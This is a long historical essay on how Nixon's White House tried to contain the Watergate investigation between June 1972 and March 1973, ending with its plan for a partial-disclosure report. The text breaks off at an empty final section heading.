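# The Watergate "modified limited hangout" and why partial disclosure failed

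## June 1972 to February 1973: the break-in and what the White House had to hide

Watergate was the political scandal that led Richard Nixon, the Republican president of the United States since January 1969, to resign on 9 August 1974. It began in June 1972 with a burglary at the offices of the Democratic Party and became a criminal case against the White House because Nixon's aides hid who was behind the burglary. On 22 March 1973, while the Senate was preparing an investigation, Nixon and four advisers discussed giving the senators a report that would admit some of the facts and leave out the rest. John Ehrlichman, one of the four, called this a "modified limited hang out".

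A limited hangout is an admission of part of the truth to keep the more damaging part hidden. The March 1973 plan failed within weeks, and Nixon's later attempts to release part of the record also failed. How much he and his advisers could safely admit depended on what they had been hiding since the summer of 1972.

### The arrests

At about 2 a.m. on 17 June 1972, police in Washington arrested five men inside the headquarters of the Democratic National Committee in the Watergate complex. Members of the same operation had broken in and bugged the offices about three weeks earlier. The men were carrying fifteen $100 bills, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Impeachment of Richard M. Nixon, President of the United States* (1974), which recommended Nixon's removal. Police found more $100 bills in their hotel room, along with a cheque drawn by E. Howard Hunt and a notebook containing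 Hunt's White House telephone number.

One of the five, James McCord, was security director of the Committee for the Re-election of the President, which ran Nixon's 1972 campaign. G. Gordon Liddy, a lawyer for the campaign's finance committee, was in charge of the operation. Liddy and Hunt were elsewhere in the Watergate Hotel that night and left when they learned of the arrests. Hunt went to his office beside the White House, put a briefcase of electronic equipment in his safe, and took out $10,000 that Liddy had given him for emergencies. That morning he handed the money to a lawyer for the burglars. John Mitchell, the campaign director, announced that the men "were not operating either in our behalf or with our consent".

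The banknotes threatened that denial. Liddy had taken five campaign donation cheques worth $114,000 and had Bernard Barker, one of the burglars, cash them through a Florida bank account. By 22 June the FBI had traced the banknotes to Barker's account and wanted to interview the two men whose names were on the cheques. Either could have told agents that his cheques had gone to Nixon's campaign.

Hunt and Liddy had also directed an earlier burglary, in 1971, while working for a secret White House unit nicknamed the Plumbers. Nixon created the unit after Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. On 3 September 1971, their team broke into the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist, Lewis Fielding. Ehrlichman had approved a covert operation to obtain the psychiatric files, on condition that nobody could trace it. A prosecutor who pressed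 Hunt about the break-in at the Democrats' offices might therefore also learn about the one at Fielding's.

### The people

| Person | Position | Part in the events of 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Nixon | President | Sought and won a second term in November |
| H. R. Haldeman | White House chief of staff | Oversaw the campaign for Nixon and controlled a secret cash fund |
| John Ehrlichman | Chief domestic adviser | Had supervised the Plumbers; took charge of the Watergate matter |
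| John Dean | Counsel to the president | Managed the cover-up from day to day |
| John Mitchell | Attorney general until March, then campaign director until July | Heard Liddy's proposals for spying on the Democrats |
| Jeb Magruder | Deputy campaign director | Passed orders to Liddy and received the results of the bugging |
| Charles Colson | Special counsel to the president | Brought Hunt into the White House |
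| E. Howard Hunt | Former CIA officer and White House consultant | Liddy's chief assistant; later pressed for money |
| G. Gordon Liddy | Former FBI agent and campaign lawyer | Devised and ran the spying operation |
| James McCord | Campaign security director | Bought the bugging equipment; one of the five men arrested |
| Donald Segretti | Campaign operative | Sabotaged Democratic candidates' campaigns |

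Nixon dealt with most of his staff through Haldeman, his chief of staff. Alexander Butterfield, an aide whose office adjoined the president's, testified that he had never known Haldeman to do anything without Nixon's knowledge. If Butterfield was right, it is hard to separate what Haldeman knew from what Nixon knew. But Butterfield was describing how the two men usually worked, which cannot prove what they told each other on a given day.

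### Containment

On 18 June Nixon put Ehrlichman in charge of the matter, and Ehrlichman assigned it to Dean. The following March, Dean told Nixon that he had "worked on a theory of containment". In the White House, containment meant keeping the investigation from going beyond the seven men first charged: the five burglars, Hunt and Liddy.

Part of the concealment involved documents. Magruder destroyed the campaign's file of intercepted conversations. Gordon Strachan, Haldeman's political assistant, testified that on 20 June Haldeman ordered him to destroy a memorandum about the campaign's "sophisticated" intelligence system. Ehrlichman and Colson decided that White House records should show that Hunt's job had ended on 1 April, well before the burglary.

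Dean obtained FBI reports from L. Patrick Gray, the bureau's acting director, and showed them to the campaign's lawyers. He sat in on the FBI's interviews with White House staff to anticipate the agents' next leads and coach the witnesses. He also arranged for Colson and four other aides to testify outside the presence of the grand jury, the panel of citizens that hears a prosecutor's evidence in private and decides whether to bring charges. The House Judiciary Committee later treated this conduct as obstruction of justice, the crime of deliberately interfering with an investigation or court case.

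Congress was a separate risk because Wright Patman, chairman of the House Banking and Currency Committee, wanted hearings on how the burglars got their money. On 15 September, Nixon, Haldeman and Dean discussed how to stop him, and on 3 October Patman's committee voted 20 to 15 to deny him the power to summon witnesses. The House Judiciary Committee concluded that the White House effort had ended the inquiry, though it found no evidence that Patman's colleagues knew Nixon was involved.

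### The statement of 29 August 1972

Nixon told a news conference on 29 August that Dean had carried out "a complete investigation" of all leads that might involve White House staff or anyone in the government, and that it showed "no one in this Administration, presently employed, was involved". The
words "presently employed" meant that the denial did not cover Hunt and Liddy, who had both left the White House.

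There had been no such investigation. The House Judiciary Committee found that Dean had neither concluded that the staff was innocent nor made a report. He had spent the summer monitoring the FBI's inquiry in order to limit its scope.

A year later Nixon (1973), in *Statement About the Watergate Investigations*, said he had relied on reports from Dean passed on by other staff. He also cited an assurance from the attorney general, Richard Kleindienst, that nobody at the White House was involved, but Kleindienst gave it on 12 September, two weeks after the news conference. Dean had seen Nixon only three times that year before mid-September: for the signing of a tax return, for photographs in the Rose Garden and for the signing of legal papers. That fits Nixon's account of second-hand reports. But those reports would probably have come through Haldeman and Ehrlichman, to whom Dean chiefly reported,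 and both knew within days of the arrests that the campaign's own people were involved.

The statement left Dean as the supposed author of findings that did not exist, which became awkward when senators began to ask about them.

### Five layers of wrongdoing

The White House had five kinds of secrets to hide, listed here roughly from least to most damaging to Nixon if admitted: the campaign's dirty tricks, the approval of the burglary, the payments to the defendants, the perjury, and the president's own part.

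Segretti carried out dirty tricks against Democratic campaigns, placing infiltrators in them and spreading false literature. His White House contact was Dwight Chapin, Nixon's appointments secretary, so the story could embarrass the staff, but it was mostly separate from the burglary. According to the WPA Film Library's *Senate Select Committee on Presidential Campaign Activities, June 25, 1973*, a catalogue entry for film of Dean's testimony, Dean described his work to cover up Segretti's activities. Dean also testified that Segretti had told him of two meetings with Hunt in Florida. Segretti pleaded guilty in 1973 and, according to the Sun Journal, wrote that October to apologise to Senator Edmund Muskie, one of the Democrats he had worked against.

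In late January 1972 Liddy presented a $1 million plan to Mitchell, then attorney general, at a meeting with Magruder and Dean. It included kidnapping, mugging, prostitutes and electronic surveillance. In February he returned with a $500,000 version that specified bugging the Democrats' headquarters. Dean told Haldeman that he opposed it. Haldeman agreed that the White House should stay out, but did not order anyone to drop the plan. Colson then telephoned Magruder and, by Magruder's account, told him to "get off the stick" and get Liddy's plans approved.

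Mitchell, Magruder and Fred LaRue, a campaign official, reviewed the scheme in Florida on 30 March. Magruder said that they approved a budget of $250,000 or $300,000. His account is the main direct evidence against Mitchell, and some later historians doubt it. It is supported by a memorandum of 31 March, in which Strachan told Haldeman that the campaign now had an intelligence system with a budget of $300,000. The House Judiciary Committee concluded that Mitchell had approved the programme and that Haldeman had concurred. Admitting this would have meant giving up a former attorney general and perhaps the chief of staff.

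On 28 June 1972 Haldeman and Ehrlichman agreed that Dean should ask Herbert Kalmbach, Nixon's personal lawyer, to raise money for the defendants. The next day Kalmbach collected $75,000 in cash from the campaign's finance chairman. Between 7 July and 19 September he had Anthony Ulasewicz, a retired New York detective, pay out $187,500. Ulasewicz left the cash in sealed, unmarked envelopes at places such as airport lockers, and the people involved used false names with one another. In September Kalmbach refused to go on, and he burned his notes in an ashtray in Dean's office.

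After the November election Hunt telephoned Colson to complain of broken promises. "We're protecting the guys who are really responsible," he said, and he asked for money. Colson recorded the call and gave the recording to Dean. Haldeman then agreed to release the remaining $328,000 of a $350,000 cash fund of campaign money that he controlled. In December Strachan took between $40,000 and $70,000 of it to LaRue, who wore rubber gloves to handle the cash and refused to give a receipt. LaRue delivered $40,000 to Hunt's lawyer. Hunt asked for more in January 1973, and Strachan handed over the rest of the fund. Another demand followed in March.

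Paying a defendant's legal fees is lawful, and the participants later said they had done only that. But Nixon himself said at a news conference in August 1973 that raising "funds for the purpose of keeping an individual from talking" is obstruction of justice. Hunt's telephone call makes the participants' account hard to believe, because he asked for cash and offered continued protection in the same conversation.

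Perjury is the crime of knowingly lying under oath about something that matters to the case. Herbert Porter, a campaign aide, lied to the grand jury on 10 August 1972 about the purpose of the money Liddy had received. Magruder told the same false story on 18 August, after rehearsing it with Dean. Later that month Egil Krogh, who had helped run the Plumbers, swore that Hunt's only trip for the White House had been to Texas, although he knew Hunt had gone to California for the Fielding break-in. In mid-September Magruder met Mitchell and Dean to agree on a false account of the meetings with Liddy, and then gave it to the grand jury. Each lie protected somebody else, so one witness who changed his testimony could expose several others to prosecution.

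On 23 June 1972 Nixon approved using the CIA to halt the FBI's inquiry, in a recorded conversation that stayed secret until August 1974. On 6 July Gray warned him by telephone that people on Nixon's staff were trying to "mortally wound" him by manipulating the two agencies. Nixon told Gray to press on with his investigation. He later cited that answer as proof of good faith, but the House Judiciary Committee pointed out that he had not asked Gray for any names. On 15 September, the day the grand jury charged the seven men, he praised Dean for "putting your fingers in the dikes every time that leaks have sprung". The remark shows that he approved of containment, but not that he knew about the cash.

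Clemency involved Nixon more directly, because only a president can pardon a federal prisoner or shorten the sentence. Hunt's wife died in December 1972, and at the end of the month he wrote to Colson that his friends had abandoned him. Colson met Hunt's lawyer on 3 and 4 January 1973 and, according to Dean, gave assurances of clemency. In April, Nixon recalled telling Colson, who had mentioned Hunt's troubles, that "we will take that into consideration". In public, Nixon denied ever authorising or knowing of any offer of clemency.

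### The trial and the Senate committee

The White House kept the scandal contained through the election, which Nixon won in a landslide on 7 November. The trial of the seven men opened in the second week of January 1973. Hunt pleaded guilty on 11 January. Four of the burglars also pleaded guilty, and the jury convicted Liddy and McCord.

The U.S. Senate's *Select Committee on Presidential Campaign Activities*, an official history of the Senate investigation, recounts that John Sirica, the chief judge of the federal district court, doubted whether all the facts had come out and urged the men awaiting sentence to cooperate with the senators. He had strong leverage because he would decide how long they spent in prison. Hunt's lawyer had already told Colson how much his client feared a long term.

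On 7 February the Senate voted 77 to 0 to create a select committee of four Democrats and three Republicans, with a budget of $500,000 and the power to demand testimony and documents. Senator Edward Kennedy had proposed the committee and by custom would have led it, but the majority leader, Mike Mansfield, feared that Kennedy's presidential ambitions would make the inquiry look partisan. Mansfield instead chose Sam Ervin of North Carolina, a 76-year-old former judge whom colleagues regarded as the Senate's authority on the Constitution.

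The prosecutors at the January trial had charged burglary and conspiracy. Ervin's committee could also investigate any cover-up and all "illegal, improper, or unethical conduct" in the 1972 campaign, including Segretti's tricks. It could seek immunity for reluctant witnesses, which would protect them from prosecution, or at least from having their testimony used against them, in exchange for testifying. Nixon's main defence against the committee was executive privilege, a president's claimed right to withhold his advisers' testimony and papers from Congress and the courts. He argued that aides would stop speaking frankly if they thought their words might become public. Ervin answered that the privilege could not cover crimes.

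## February to 21 March 1973: full disclosure is considered and rejected

In late February 1973 Nixon began meeting Dean regularly to decide how to deal with Ervin's committee. A hidden taping system recorded their conversations. Over the next three weeks the two men and Haldeman considered telling the public everything several times, and each time they decided against it. They thought they could survive the embarrassment, but they could not find a way to tell the truth without exposing colleagues, and eventually themselves, to criminal charges.

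### The cost of saying nothing

The Senate Judiciary Committee opened hearings on 28 February on Nixon's nomination of Gray as permanent director of the FBI. That morning Dean told Nixon that Gray was "very comfortable in all of the decisions" he had made. Gray then told the senators that he had given Dean FBI reports on Watergate, and they became more interested in Dean than in Gray. By 13 March they were preparing to invite Dean to testify. A week later Dean reported that the committee was split seven to seven, and said he did not think the nomination was worth saving.

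The publicity also damaged the cover-up. Dean complained to Nixon on 21 March that he could no longer deal easily with the many people involved because Gray had put him on the front pages, and Nixon replied, "Your cover's broken."

Nixon intended to use executive privilege to keep his aides from testifying, but he needed to offer the senators something. In the Nixon Presidential Library's *Transcript of a Recording of a Meeting* for 28 February, he and Dean favour written answers to written questions, which Nixon thought would seem "reasonable in the public mind". Dean explained on 13 March that an aide could answer written questions "artfully, accurately", but that cross-examination was "another ball game" (transcript by House Judiciary Committee staff, 1974).

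At the same meeting they discussed how to extend the privilege to Colson, who was leaving the White House. Dean and Haldeman wanted to make him an unpaid consultant, on paper only, and to backdate the appointment to the previous Saturday to avoid a gap in his protection. Nixon went along with this for Colson but said that doing the same for Chapin would be "such an obvious fraud".

Dean expected Ervin's public hearings to begin around 1 May. Howard Baker, the senior Republican on the committee, wanted to call the most prominent witnesses first because he thought the public would lose interest after a week. Nixon saw the sense in that but would not risk having his staff face "a lot of tough questions by a smart goddamned lawyer".

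The nearest deadline was Friday 23 March, when Sirica was due to sentence Hunt, Liddy and the burglars. Dean feared the judge would say from the bench that more senior people were involved. Prosecutors also planned to bring the convicted men back before the grand jury the following week, and Sirica could offer to reconsider the sentences of those who talked. Nixon worried that "we're damned by the courts before Ervin could even get there".

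### 13 March: the "hang-out road"

Dean was preparing Nixon for a news conference. The hardest question on his list was why a White House with nothing to hide would not make public everything it knew, including the Dean report. No such report existed, despite what Nixon had told the country the previous August.

They then discussed how the witnesses would perform. Dean thought the worst would be Hugh Sloan, the campaign's former treasurer, who had handled the cash. He said Sloan was scared and weak, and had "a compulsion to, uh, cleanse his soul by confession". Campaign colleagues were giving Sloan "a lot of stroking" to settle him down.

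Nixon asked whether Strachan, Haldeman's assistant, had known about Watergate, and Dean said yes. Nixon concluded that Haldeman had known too ("Well, then, Bob knew"), but then allowed that Strachan might not have told him. Dean said that Strachan would "stonewall it", meaning deny all knowledge, and had already done so in two interviews. Nixon began to say that Strachan should do this in the interests of something, then stopped and said, "I suppose we can't call that justice, can we?"

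Near the end of the meeting Nixon asked, "Is it too late to, to, frankly, go the hang-out road?" To let it all hang out was slang for hiding nothing. He answered, "Yes, it is," and Dean said, "I think it is." Nixon said that the hang-out road was "going to have to be rejected" and that he understood it already had been. "It was kicked around," Dean replied. Nixon recalled that Ehrlichman "always felt that it should be hang-out". Dean thought he had persuaded Ehrlichman otherwise. "There is a certain domino situation here," he said, and if some things started to go, many others would follow.

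Nixon explained that he was thinking of giving "the true story about Watergate" to friendly public relations contacts, not of sending aides to testify. Dean said nobody would believe it. He said the press and the Democrats would never accept that the White House had no part in the break-in, or that Chapin had hired Segretti on his own initiative.

But the story Dean called true was already incomplete. He had told Nixon minutes earlier that Strachan knew about Watergate, and he now added that some people in the White House had seen "the fruits of it", which he dismissed as "another story". He was probably right that the public would be sceptical, and it would have had good reason to be.

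Dean preferred a distraction. William Sullivan, a former senior FBI official, was offering to describe how earlier presidents had used the bureau for political purposes. Nixon asked whether Dean meant a red herring, and Dean said he did.

### 17 March: a report without the bugging

Four days later, on 17 March, Nixon proposed that Dean write Ervin "a very general statement" before the hearings began, according to the Nixon Presidential Library's *Transcript of Recording of a Meeting*. He warned that if it became too specific, the senators would ask "why did you withhold something". He therefore wanted Dean to give his conclusions and invite the committee to review them. A bare conclusion would contain few facts for anyone to check, and so would draw less attention to what was missing.

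Dean suggested going further and collecting sworn statements from the staff. These could admit that the White House had known of a campaign intelligence operation but say that nobody had expected it to do anything criminal. Nixon asked whether Dean had heard any talk of bugging at his meetings with Mitchell and Liddy. Dean said that Liddy had raised it. "Well, you won't need to say in your statement the bugging," Nixon told him. Dean agreed. His statement would have been largely accurate but would have omitted the fact that the senators most needed to know.

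They then worked out who could be sacrificed. Nixon thought they should admit the Segretti affair, which he considered less serious than people believed: "you gotta give'em some meat, so give 'em Chapin." He wanted the blame for the burglary itself to stop at Liddy and his men.

The obstacle was Magruder, whom Dean described as the man most responsible. Dean said that if Magruder ever saw himself sinking, "he will reach out to grab everybody he can get hold of", so they could not let him take the blame alone.

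Dean also told Nixon about the break-in at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. The burglars had returned a borrowed camera with the film still inside to the CIA, which had since passed the pictures to the Justice Department. One showed Liddy "standing proud as punch" outside the office, with the doctor's name visible. Nixon said this was the first he had heard of the break-in. He and Dean agreed the break-in was irrelevant to Ervin's inquiry, but Dean had just explained how the photograph could lead an investigator to Liddy's job at the White House.

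### 20 March: "make it very incomplete"

Haldeman was the most willing to make something public. On the evening of 20 March, he told Nixon that he would happily admit knowing that Chapin had recruited a college friend to play tricks on the Democrats. He had listened to Dean's two-hour taped interview with Segretti and would have been glad for CBS to broadcast it that night. He said it was not nearly as bad as what most people already imagined.

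In the Nixon Presidential Library's *Transcript of a Recording of a Meeting* for that evening, Haldeman raised the difficulty of what would come next, asking "can't the truth stop at the truth". He believed that staying silent to protect the people responsible for the burglary was making him and Chapin look guilty. Nixon replied that those people "unfortunately are also our friends".

Nixon and Haldeman were choosing to look guilty of a cover-up because the truth might convict Mitchell, a former attorney general. Nixon said that fighting over executive privilege in the courts would take a long time and would leave them with "the story of cover-up". Haldeman started to say that this was worse than the alternative, then corrected himself and said it was not worse than Mitchell going to jail for perjury or complicity. Nixon said that he had weighed that too.

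Haldeman also saw the danger in releasing only part of the story. If Nixon's supporters said "that's all there is", and one more fact then emerged, "you're even more sunk". He proposed that each aide answer the existing charges without claiming to tell the whole truth. Nixon agreed that they should never claim to be complete.

That evening Haldeman told Nixon about the $350,000 in campaign cash he had controlled, but not that LaRue had used it to pay the defendants. Haldeman said the money had gone back to the campaign and "was not spent". Dean told Nixon about the payments the next morning.

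Less than half an hour after Haldeman left, Nixon telephoned Dean, who had been drafting a letter with Richard Moore, a White House lawyer. Dean said that the more they worked on it, the more problems their answers created. He now favoured "a stonewall, with lots of noises that we are always willing to cooperate".

Nixon still wanted a statement because he did not want to seem to be telling Congress and the public to go to hell, and because his Cabinet needed reassurance before it would defend him. According to the Nixon Presidential Library's *Transcript of a Recording of a Telephone Conversation*, he wanted to be able to say that Dean had made "a complete statement", but told Dean to "make it very incomplete". The statement was to list the most prominent aides and say what each had not done. This contradicted what Nixon had just agreed with Haldeman. A single new fact could discredit a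 statement presented as complete, while an answer to particular charges could survive new facts.

Dean asked for half an hour to describe "the whole picture" and its weak points. Nixon agreed to see him at ten the next morning, saying that he first wanted to know "where all the bodies are".

### 21 March, morning: the "cancer" conversation

The meeting began at 10:12 and lasted more than an hour and a half. Dean told Nixon, "We have a cancer—within, close to the Presidency, that's growing." He said it was growing because "we're being blackmailed" and because more people would soon have to commit perjury to protect others.

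He went through the story from Liddy's first proposals to the payments to the defendants. He said Magruder, Porter and Krogh had lied to the grand jury. The payments troubled him most because he, Haldeman, Ehrlichman and Mitchell were all involved, "and that's an obstruction of justice".

Nixon later maintained that he had not known about the payments before that day. In the Nixon Presidential Library's *Transcript of a Recording of a Meeting*, however, Nixon himself brings up the "Cuban Committee", a supposed charity that served as cover for the money. When Dean said that Mitchell's fundraiser had approached Thomas Pappas, a wealthy Republican donor, Nixon answered, "I know." Much of the detail may have been new to him, but he seems to have already known about the payments.

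Hunt had sent a new demand through Paul O'Brien, a lawyer for the campaign. He wanted about $72,000 for himself and $50,000 for his lawyers, and his deadline had passed the day before. Dean said Hunt threatened that, if he wasn't paid, he would bring Ehrlichman "down to his knees and put him in jail" for the "seamy things" Hunt had done for Ehrlichman and Krogh, including the Ellsberg break-in.

When Nixon asked how much money they needed, Dean estimated a million dollars over two years. "We could get that," Nixon said, adding that they could get it in cash. Dean warned that the blackmail would continue after the men went to prison and that each payment would add to the obstruction of justice. Nixon wondered aloud whether the payments did not "have to be continued".

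When Dean said that granting Hunt clemency might draw the president further in, Nixon replied, "No it's wrong, that's for sure." In the transcript, the remark concerns clemency, not money. Even on clemency, the two men had mostly discussed whether it was politically possible.

Nixon asked whether "a complete disclosure" wasn't the best plan, and said that would be his view. Dean suggested a new grand jury, with immunity for some witnesses, but warned that some people would still have to go to jail. When Nixon asked who, Dean said, "I think I could, for one." Nixon said he could not see a case against Dean, and added that it was sometimes good to give investigators "something, and then they don't want the bigger fish".

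After Haldeman joined them, Nixon explained his reluctance to disclose everything. "I don't want any criminal liability," he said, meaning for the White House staff and, he hoped, for the campaign's people as well. He did not care about the publicity, because he thought full disclosure would mean about a month of bad press and he could take that.

This left them with three courses, none of which they liked:

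- **Stop at Liddy.** Haldeman pointed out that this required "continued perjury by Magruder". Nixon added that it also required total control over the defendants.
- **Go to a grand jury.** Nixon liked the idea because the proceedings were secret and gave him a reason to refuse Ervin. Witnesses could say that they did not remember. Dean warned him that once they involved the criminal justice system "there is really no control over that".
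- **"Hunker down and fight it."** Dean called this a very high risk. Something would break, and Nixon would then appear to have covered up.

Dean came closest to a solution when he considered how to deal with Hunt's blackmail. If they told a grand jury everything, he said, Hunt would have nothing left to sell, and they could answer his revelations with "what's new?" Nixon asked whether "everything" included Ehrlichman's use of Hunt against Ellsberg. Dean said it did. "I wouldn't throw that out," Nixon said, and Dean quickly gave way. But this was the secret Hunt was threatening to reveal, so any disclosure that omitted it would have left him able to blackmail them.

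So they came back to paying Hunt. In the short term, Nixon told Dean, "you've got no choice with Hunt but the hundred and twenty". He called it a way to buy time and said, "you better damn well get that done, but fast". He also asked whether they would ever have a choice about Hunt, who would eventually talk if he did not get out of prison. Nixon seems to have understood that the money could delay exposure but not prevent it.

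### 21 March, afternoon: looking for a statement

Nixon, Haldeman, Ehrlichman and Dean met at 5:20 to try again. "You come up with all questions and no answers," Ehrlichman said. Dean suggested a panel of Justice Department officials who could question the staff and promise not to prosecute them. Haldeman predicted that people would call it "a super cover-up".

Ehrlichman wanted Dean to write a report to the president instead. He thought a "fairly credible document" could limit the argument to fewer issues. He also suggested attaching a list of the FBI interviews that Dean had seen. If the report later proved false, Nixon could say that he had relied on his lawyer in good faith.

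Nixon again asked for something general. He said the trouble with a specific report was that "this proves this one and that proves that one", until they had proved it all. Dean was unenthusiastic, calling a statement a "temporary answer" that did nothing to remove the cancer.

The Nixon Presidential Library's *Transcript of a Recording of a Meeting* for that afternoon shows Ehrlichman then suggesting a more honest version, in which Dean would report everything he knew and Nixon would dismiss some people and send the findings to the Justice Department. "Where would you stop it?" Nixon asked, and suggested Magruder. "Christ, I don't know where it stops," Ehrlichman replied. Haldeman thought Magruder, Chapin, Dean and probably he himself would go to jail, though the others disputed some of the names.

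Dean pointed out that he had almost no first-hand knowledge that could convict anyone. He could give a grand jury only "a focus plus leads". Ehrlichman saw at once the danger that investigators would follow those leads. By then the men had considered several limited admissions, each of which would have led investigators to someone who knew something worse.

| What they might admit | Who would face questions | What that person could reveal |
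|---|---|---|
| Chapin recruited Segretti to play tricks | Kalmbach, who paid Segretti | His secret cash, and his payments to the detective Ulasewicz, who had also delivered money to the defendants |
| The campaign had a lawful intelligence operation | Dean and Magruder | Liddy's proposals to Mitchell, including bugging |
| Liddy went beyond his orders | Magruder | Who had pressed Liddy for results, and Magruder's own perjury |
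| Supporters helped with the defendants' legal costs | LaRue and Strachan | Haldeman's $350,000 fund |
| Hunt did national security work for the White House | Hunt and Krogh | The Ellsberg break-in and Ehrlichman's role |

The aides faced a dilemma that ruled out full disclosure and made partial disclosure hard to design. They looked guilty if they said nothing, but any true fact they released gave investigators a reason to question the next witness, who would have to confess, refuse to answer or lie under oath. A vaguer statement carried less of this risk but was also less likely to satisfy anyone.

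Ehrlichman also suggested that the press secretary say nobody in the White House had known about, planned or helped with the burglary. "And it happens to be true," he said, "as for that transaction." Nixon laughed and repeated the qualification. Dean said he did not think it was good. When Ehrlichman suggested that Mitchell might make his own disclosure, Nixon asked what he could disclose "that isn't going to blow something".

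Nixon asked what they would do about Hunt's demand. Dean said that Mitchell and LaRue knew of it and were in a position to act. "We have to do something," Nixon said. They broke up at about six o'clock without choosing a statement, and agreed to continue the next day.

That evening LaRue sent $75,000 in cash to Hunt's lawyer, William Bittman, according to the House Judiciary Committee's impeachment report. The recordings show that Nixon knew Hunt's demand was blackmail and urged Dean to meet it. His words may not have caused the payment, however, because Dean had already spoken to Mitchell about the demand the night before.

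## 22 March 1973: the plan for a limited hangout and the origin of the phrase

Nixon dictated his recollections of 21 March onto a cassette, which the Watergate Special Prosecution Force transcribed. He called Hunt's demand "pure blackmail" and said Dean feared prosecution for his part in "taking care of the defendants". He thought Krogh had put himself in "a straight position of perjury", and he understood that Strachan had known about Watergate. He also said he had just learned of the operation against Ellsberg "for the first time", although Dean had described the break-in to him four days earlier.

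Nixon thought it would be "too dangerous" to hold out without making a statement. He hoped that Mitchell, who was to meet the others in the morning, would "put his mind to this thing". The next day they planned a statement clearing the White House staff, but Nixon had already recorded himself describing several facts that would make it false.

On 20 March Haldeman had told Nixon that the $350,000 in campaign cash "was not spent". On the morning of 22 March he explained that Mitchell and LaRue had drawn on it whenever a defendant needed money and threatened to talk. In the Nixon Presidential Library's *Transcript of a Recording of a Meeting Between the President* and Haldeman, he describes Strachan opening his safe, taking out "X thousand dollars" and "trudging over to LaRue's". Haldeman thought they could "certainly claim" that Strachan had not known what the cash was for.

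Nixon tried out a simpler story, in which the money was for opinion polls, was left over after the election and went back to the campaign. "Period. Right?" he asked. He then wondered whether anyone would have to account for the money after that, and Haldeman said the campaign would.

Haldeman also passed on Dean's argument for cutting their losses. Dean reasoned that the people involved were "going to be killed anyway", so it might as well be with a "clean bullet now". Nixon said he did not know, and arranged to see Mitchell and the others after lunch.

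### Designing the report

Nixon met with Mitchell, Haldeman, Ehrlichman and Dean from 1:57 to 3:43 p.m. in his office in the Executive Office Building, beside the White House. The Nixon Presidential Library's *Transcript of a Recording of a Meeting Among the President, John Dean...* consists of excerpts that prosecutors later used as an exhibit at Mitchell's trial.

Mitchell had come to argue that Nixon should relax his position on executive privilege. He wanted some former and current aides to testify "under controlled circumstances", on terms worked out with Ervin, either directly or through Baker. He also wanted "a damn good PR team", so that the facts could come out without "a political road show". Nixon was willing to negotiate, but he would not let his staff testify in open session.

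Mitchell also revived the idea of a written report by Dean on Segretti and Watergate. Nixon said they had tried that and still had "grave doubts". Mitchell had once shared those doubts, but he thought the FBI's reports and the January trial now gave Dean documents to rely on.

Dean had already written the part on Segretti and saw no major problems with it. He had not started on Watergate. "I really can't say if I can do it," he told them.

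Nixon wanted Dean's report to find that one named person after another was "not involved", without trying to answer every leaked story and charge. Mitchell and Dean worried about its effect on the convicted men's appeals. Haldeman saw no difficulty, because Dean would be "only dealing with the White House involvement" and "not dealing with the campaign".

Much of the concealment came from that restriction. Mitchell, Magruder and LaRue had all worked for the campaign, so Dean could leave them out without writing anything false about them.

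Nixon then improvised the text, in which Dean would say that he had checked the FBI records and read the grand jury testimony, and "these are my conclusions, chit, chit, chit, chit". The testimony was a poor foundation, since Dean had told Nixon only the day before that Magruder, Porter and Krogh had lied to the grand jury. Haldeman suggested that Dean spend the weekend writing, and Nixon offered him Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland, where he could get away from the telephone.

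Ehrlichman wanted Nixon to publish Dean's report. Dean preferred to give it to Ervin and Baker in confidence, on the same terms as the FBI reports they were receiving, and have Nixon announce that he had turned it over. The White House could then argue that its aides had little to add and should not have to appear in what Dean called "a circus".

Nixon objected at first that an unpublished report would not serve their purpose, since "what we're fighting is a public relations battle". He asked whether they could still tell the public that a report existed and supported him. Haldeman said Ron Ziegler, the press secretary, could announce that. The public would then hear the conclusion without seeing the evidence. By the end of the meeting Nixon was rehearsing how he would present the report to a senator.

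Ehrlichman thought Nixon could offer the report to Ervin on condition that they first agreed "on how witnesses will be treated up there". Dean suggested that Kleindienst telephone Ervin and Baker that day to arrange a private meeting, and Haldeman wanted it held on Monday, before the committee met.

### The witnesses, and the one who would not appear

Haldeman said that under Mitchell's proposal everybody would testify, "including Ehrlichman and me—everybody except John Dean". He was willing to testify, and saw no argument for holding himself and Ehrlichman back if others testified, provided the senators questioned them in private executive session. He admitted that it would be tough to have "the big fish" in front of television cameras.

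Nixon also liked closed sessions because an aide could decline to answer on grounds of executive privilege without suffering what Nixon called "guilt by the Fifth Amendment", the suspicion that falls on a witness who publicly invokes the right against self-incrimination. Mitchell expected the report to reduce the number of witnesses, so that the committee would not conduct "a buck-shot operation".

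Someone suggested inviting the senators to the Roosevelt Room of the White House or to Blair House, the government's guest house, but Ehrlichman said that would never work. He thought the committee might accept closed sessions, though, because the senators were also worried about the standoff over privilege. Mitchell pointed out that the alternative for both sides was long litigation.

Dean would stay away because, as the president's lawyer, he could claim a duty of confidentiality. Nixon rehearsed the argument that Dean had acted "always just as counsel" and never "as an operator". Dean sounded less sure. He said he had been "all over this thing like a wet blanket" and that everywhere the senators looked they were "going to find Dean".

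Haldeman suggested that Dean volunteer a private statement that he had recommended Liddy for the campaign job, and called the recommendation Dean's only possible "substantive involvement". But Dean had also helped arrange the payments and had rehearsed Magruder's false testimony with him. Nixon said they should draw the line there, "so we give them some of it—not give them all of it".

Nixon called the Dean report "critical" because it would take the place of Dean's testimony. The White House could tell the senators that it contained everything he knew. But the senators questioning Gray were already interested in Dean, and they were likely to want his testimony more if he wrote the report on which the whole defence rested and then became the only aide excused from questions.

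### Ehrlichman's fallback

Ehrlichman wanted to publish the report partly in case, as he put it, "some corner of this thing comes unstuck". Nixon could then call the report "the document I relied on". Nixon added, "This is all we knew." Speaking as Nixon, Ehrlichman then called the new development "a surprise to me" and said he would "fire A, B, C, and D—now".

Ehrlichman had suggested something similar the day before, when he said that Nixon could claim to have relied on his lawyer in good faith. Even a false report could protect Nixon if he appeared to have believed it. The more later evidence discredited Dean, the more it would seem that Nixon's own staff had deceived him.

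The plan would work only if nobody could show what Nixon already knew. Dean had told him much of the story on 21 March and Haldeman had filled in some of the rest that morning, and both conversations were on tape.

The fallback also depended on the loyalty of the people Nixon would have to fire. "A, B, C, and D" would probably have included some of the men in the room. Once he had fired them and blamed them for deceiving him, they would have had much less reason to keep quiet about what they had told him.

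### Objections in the room

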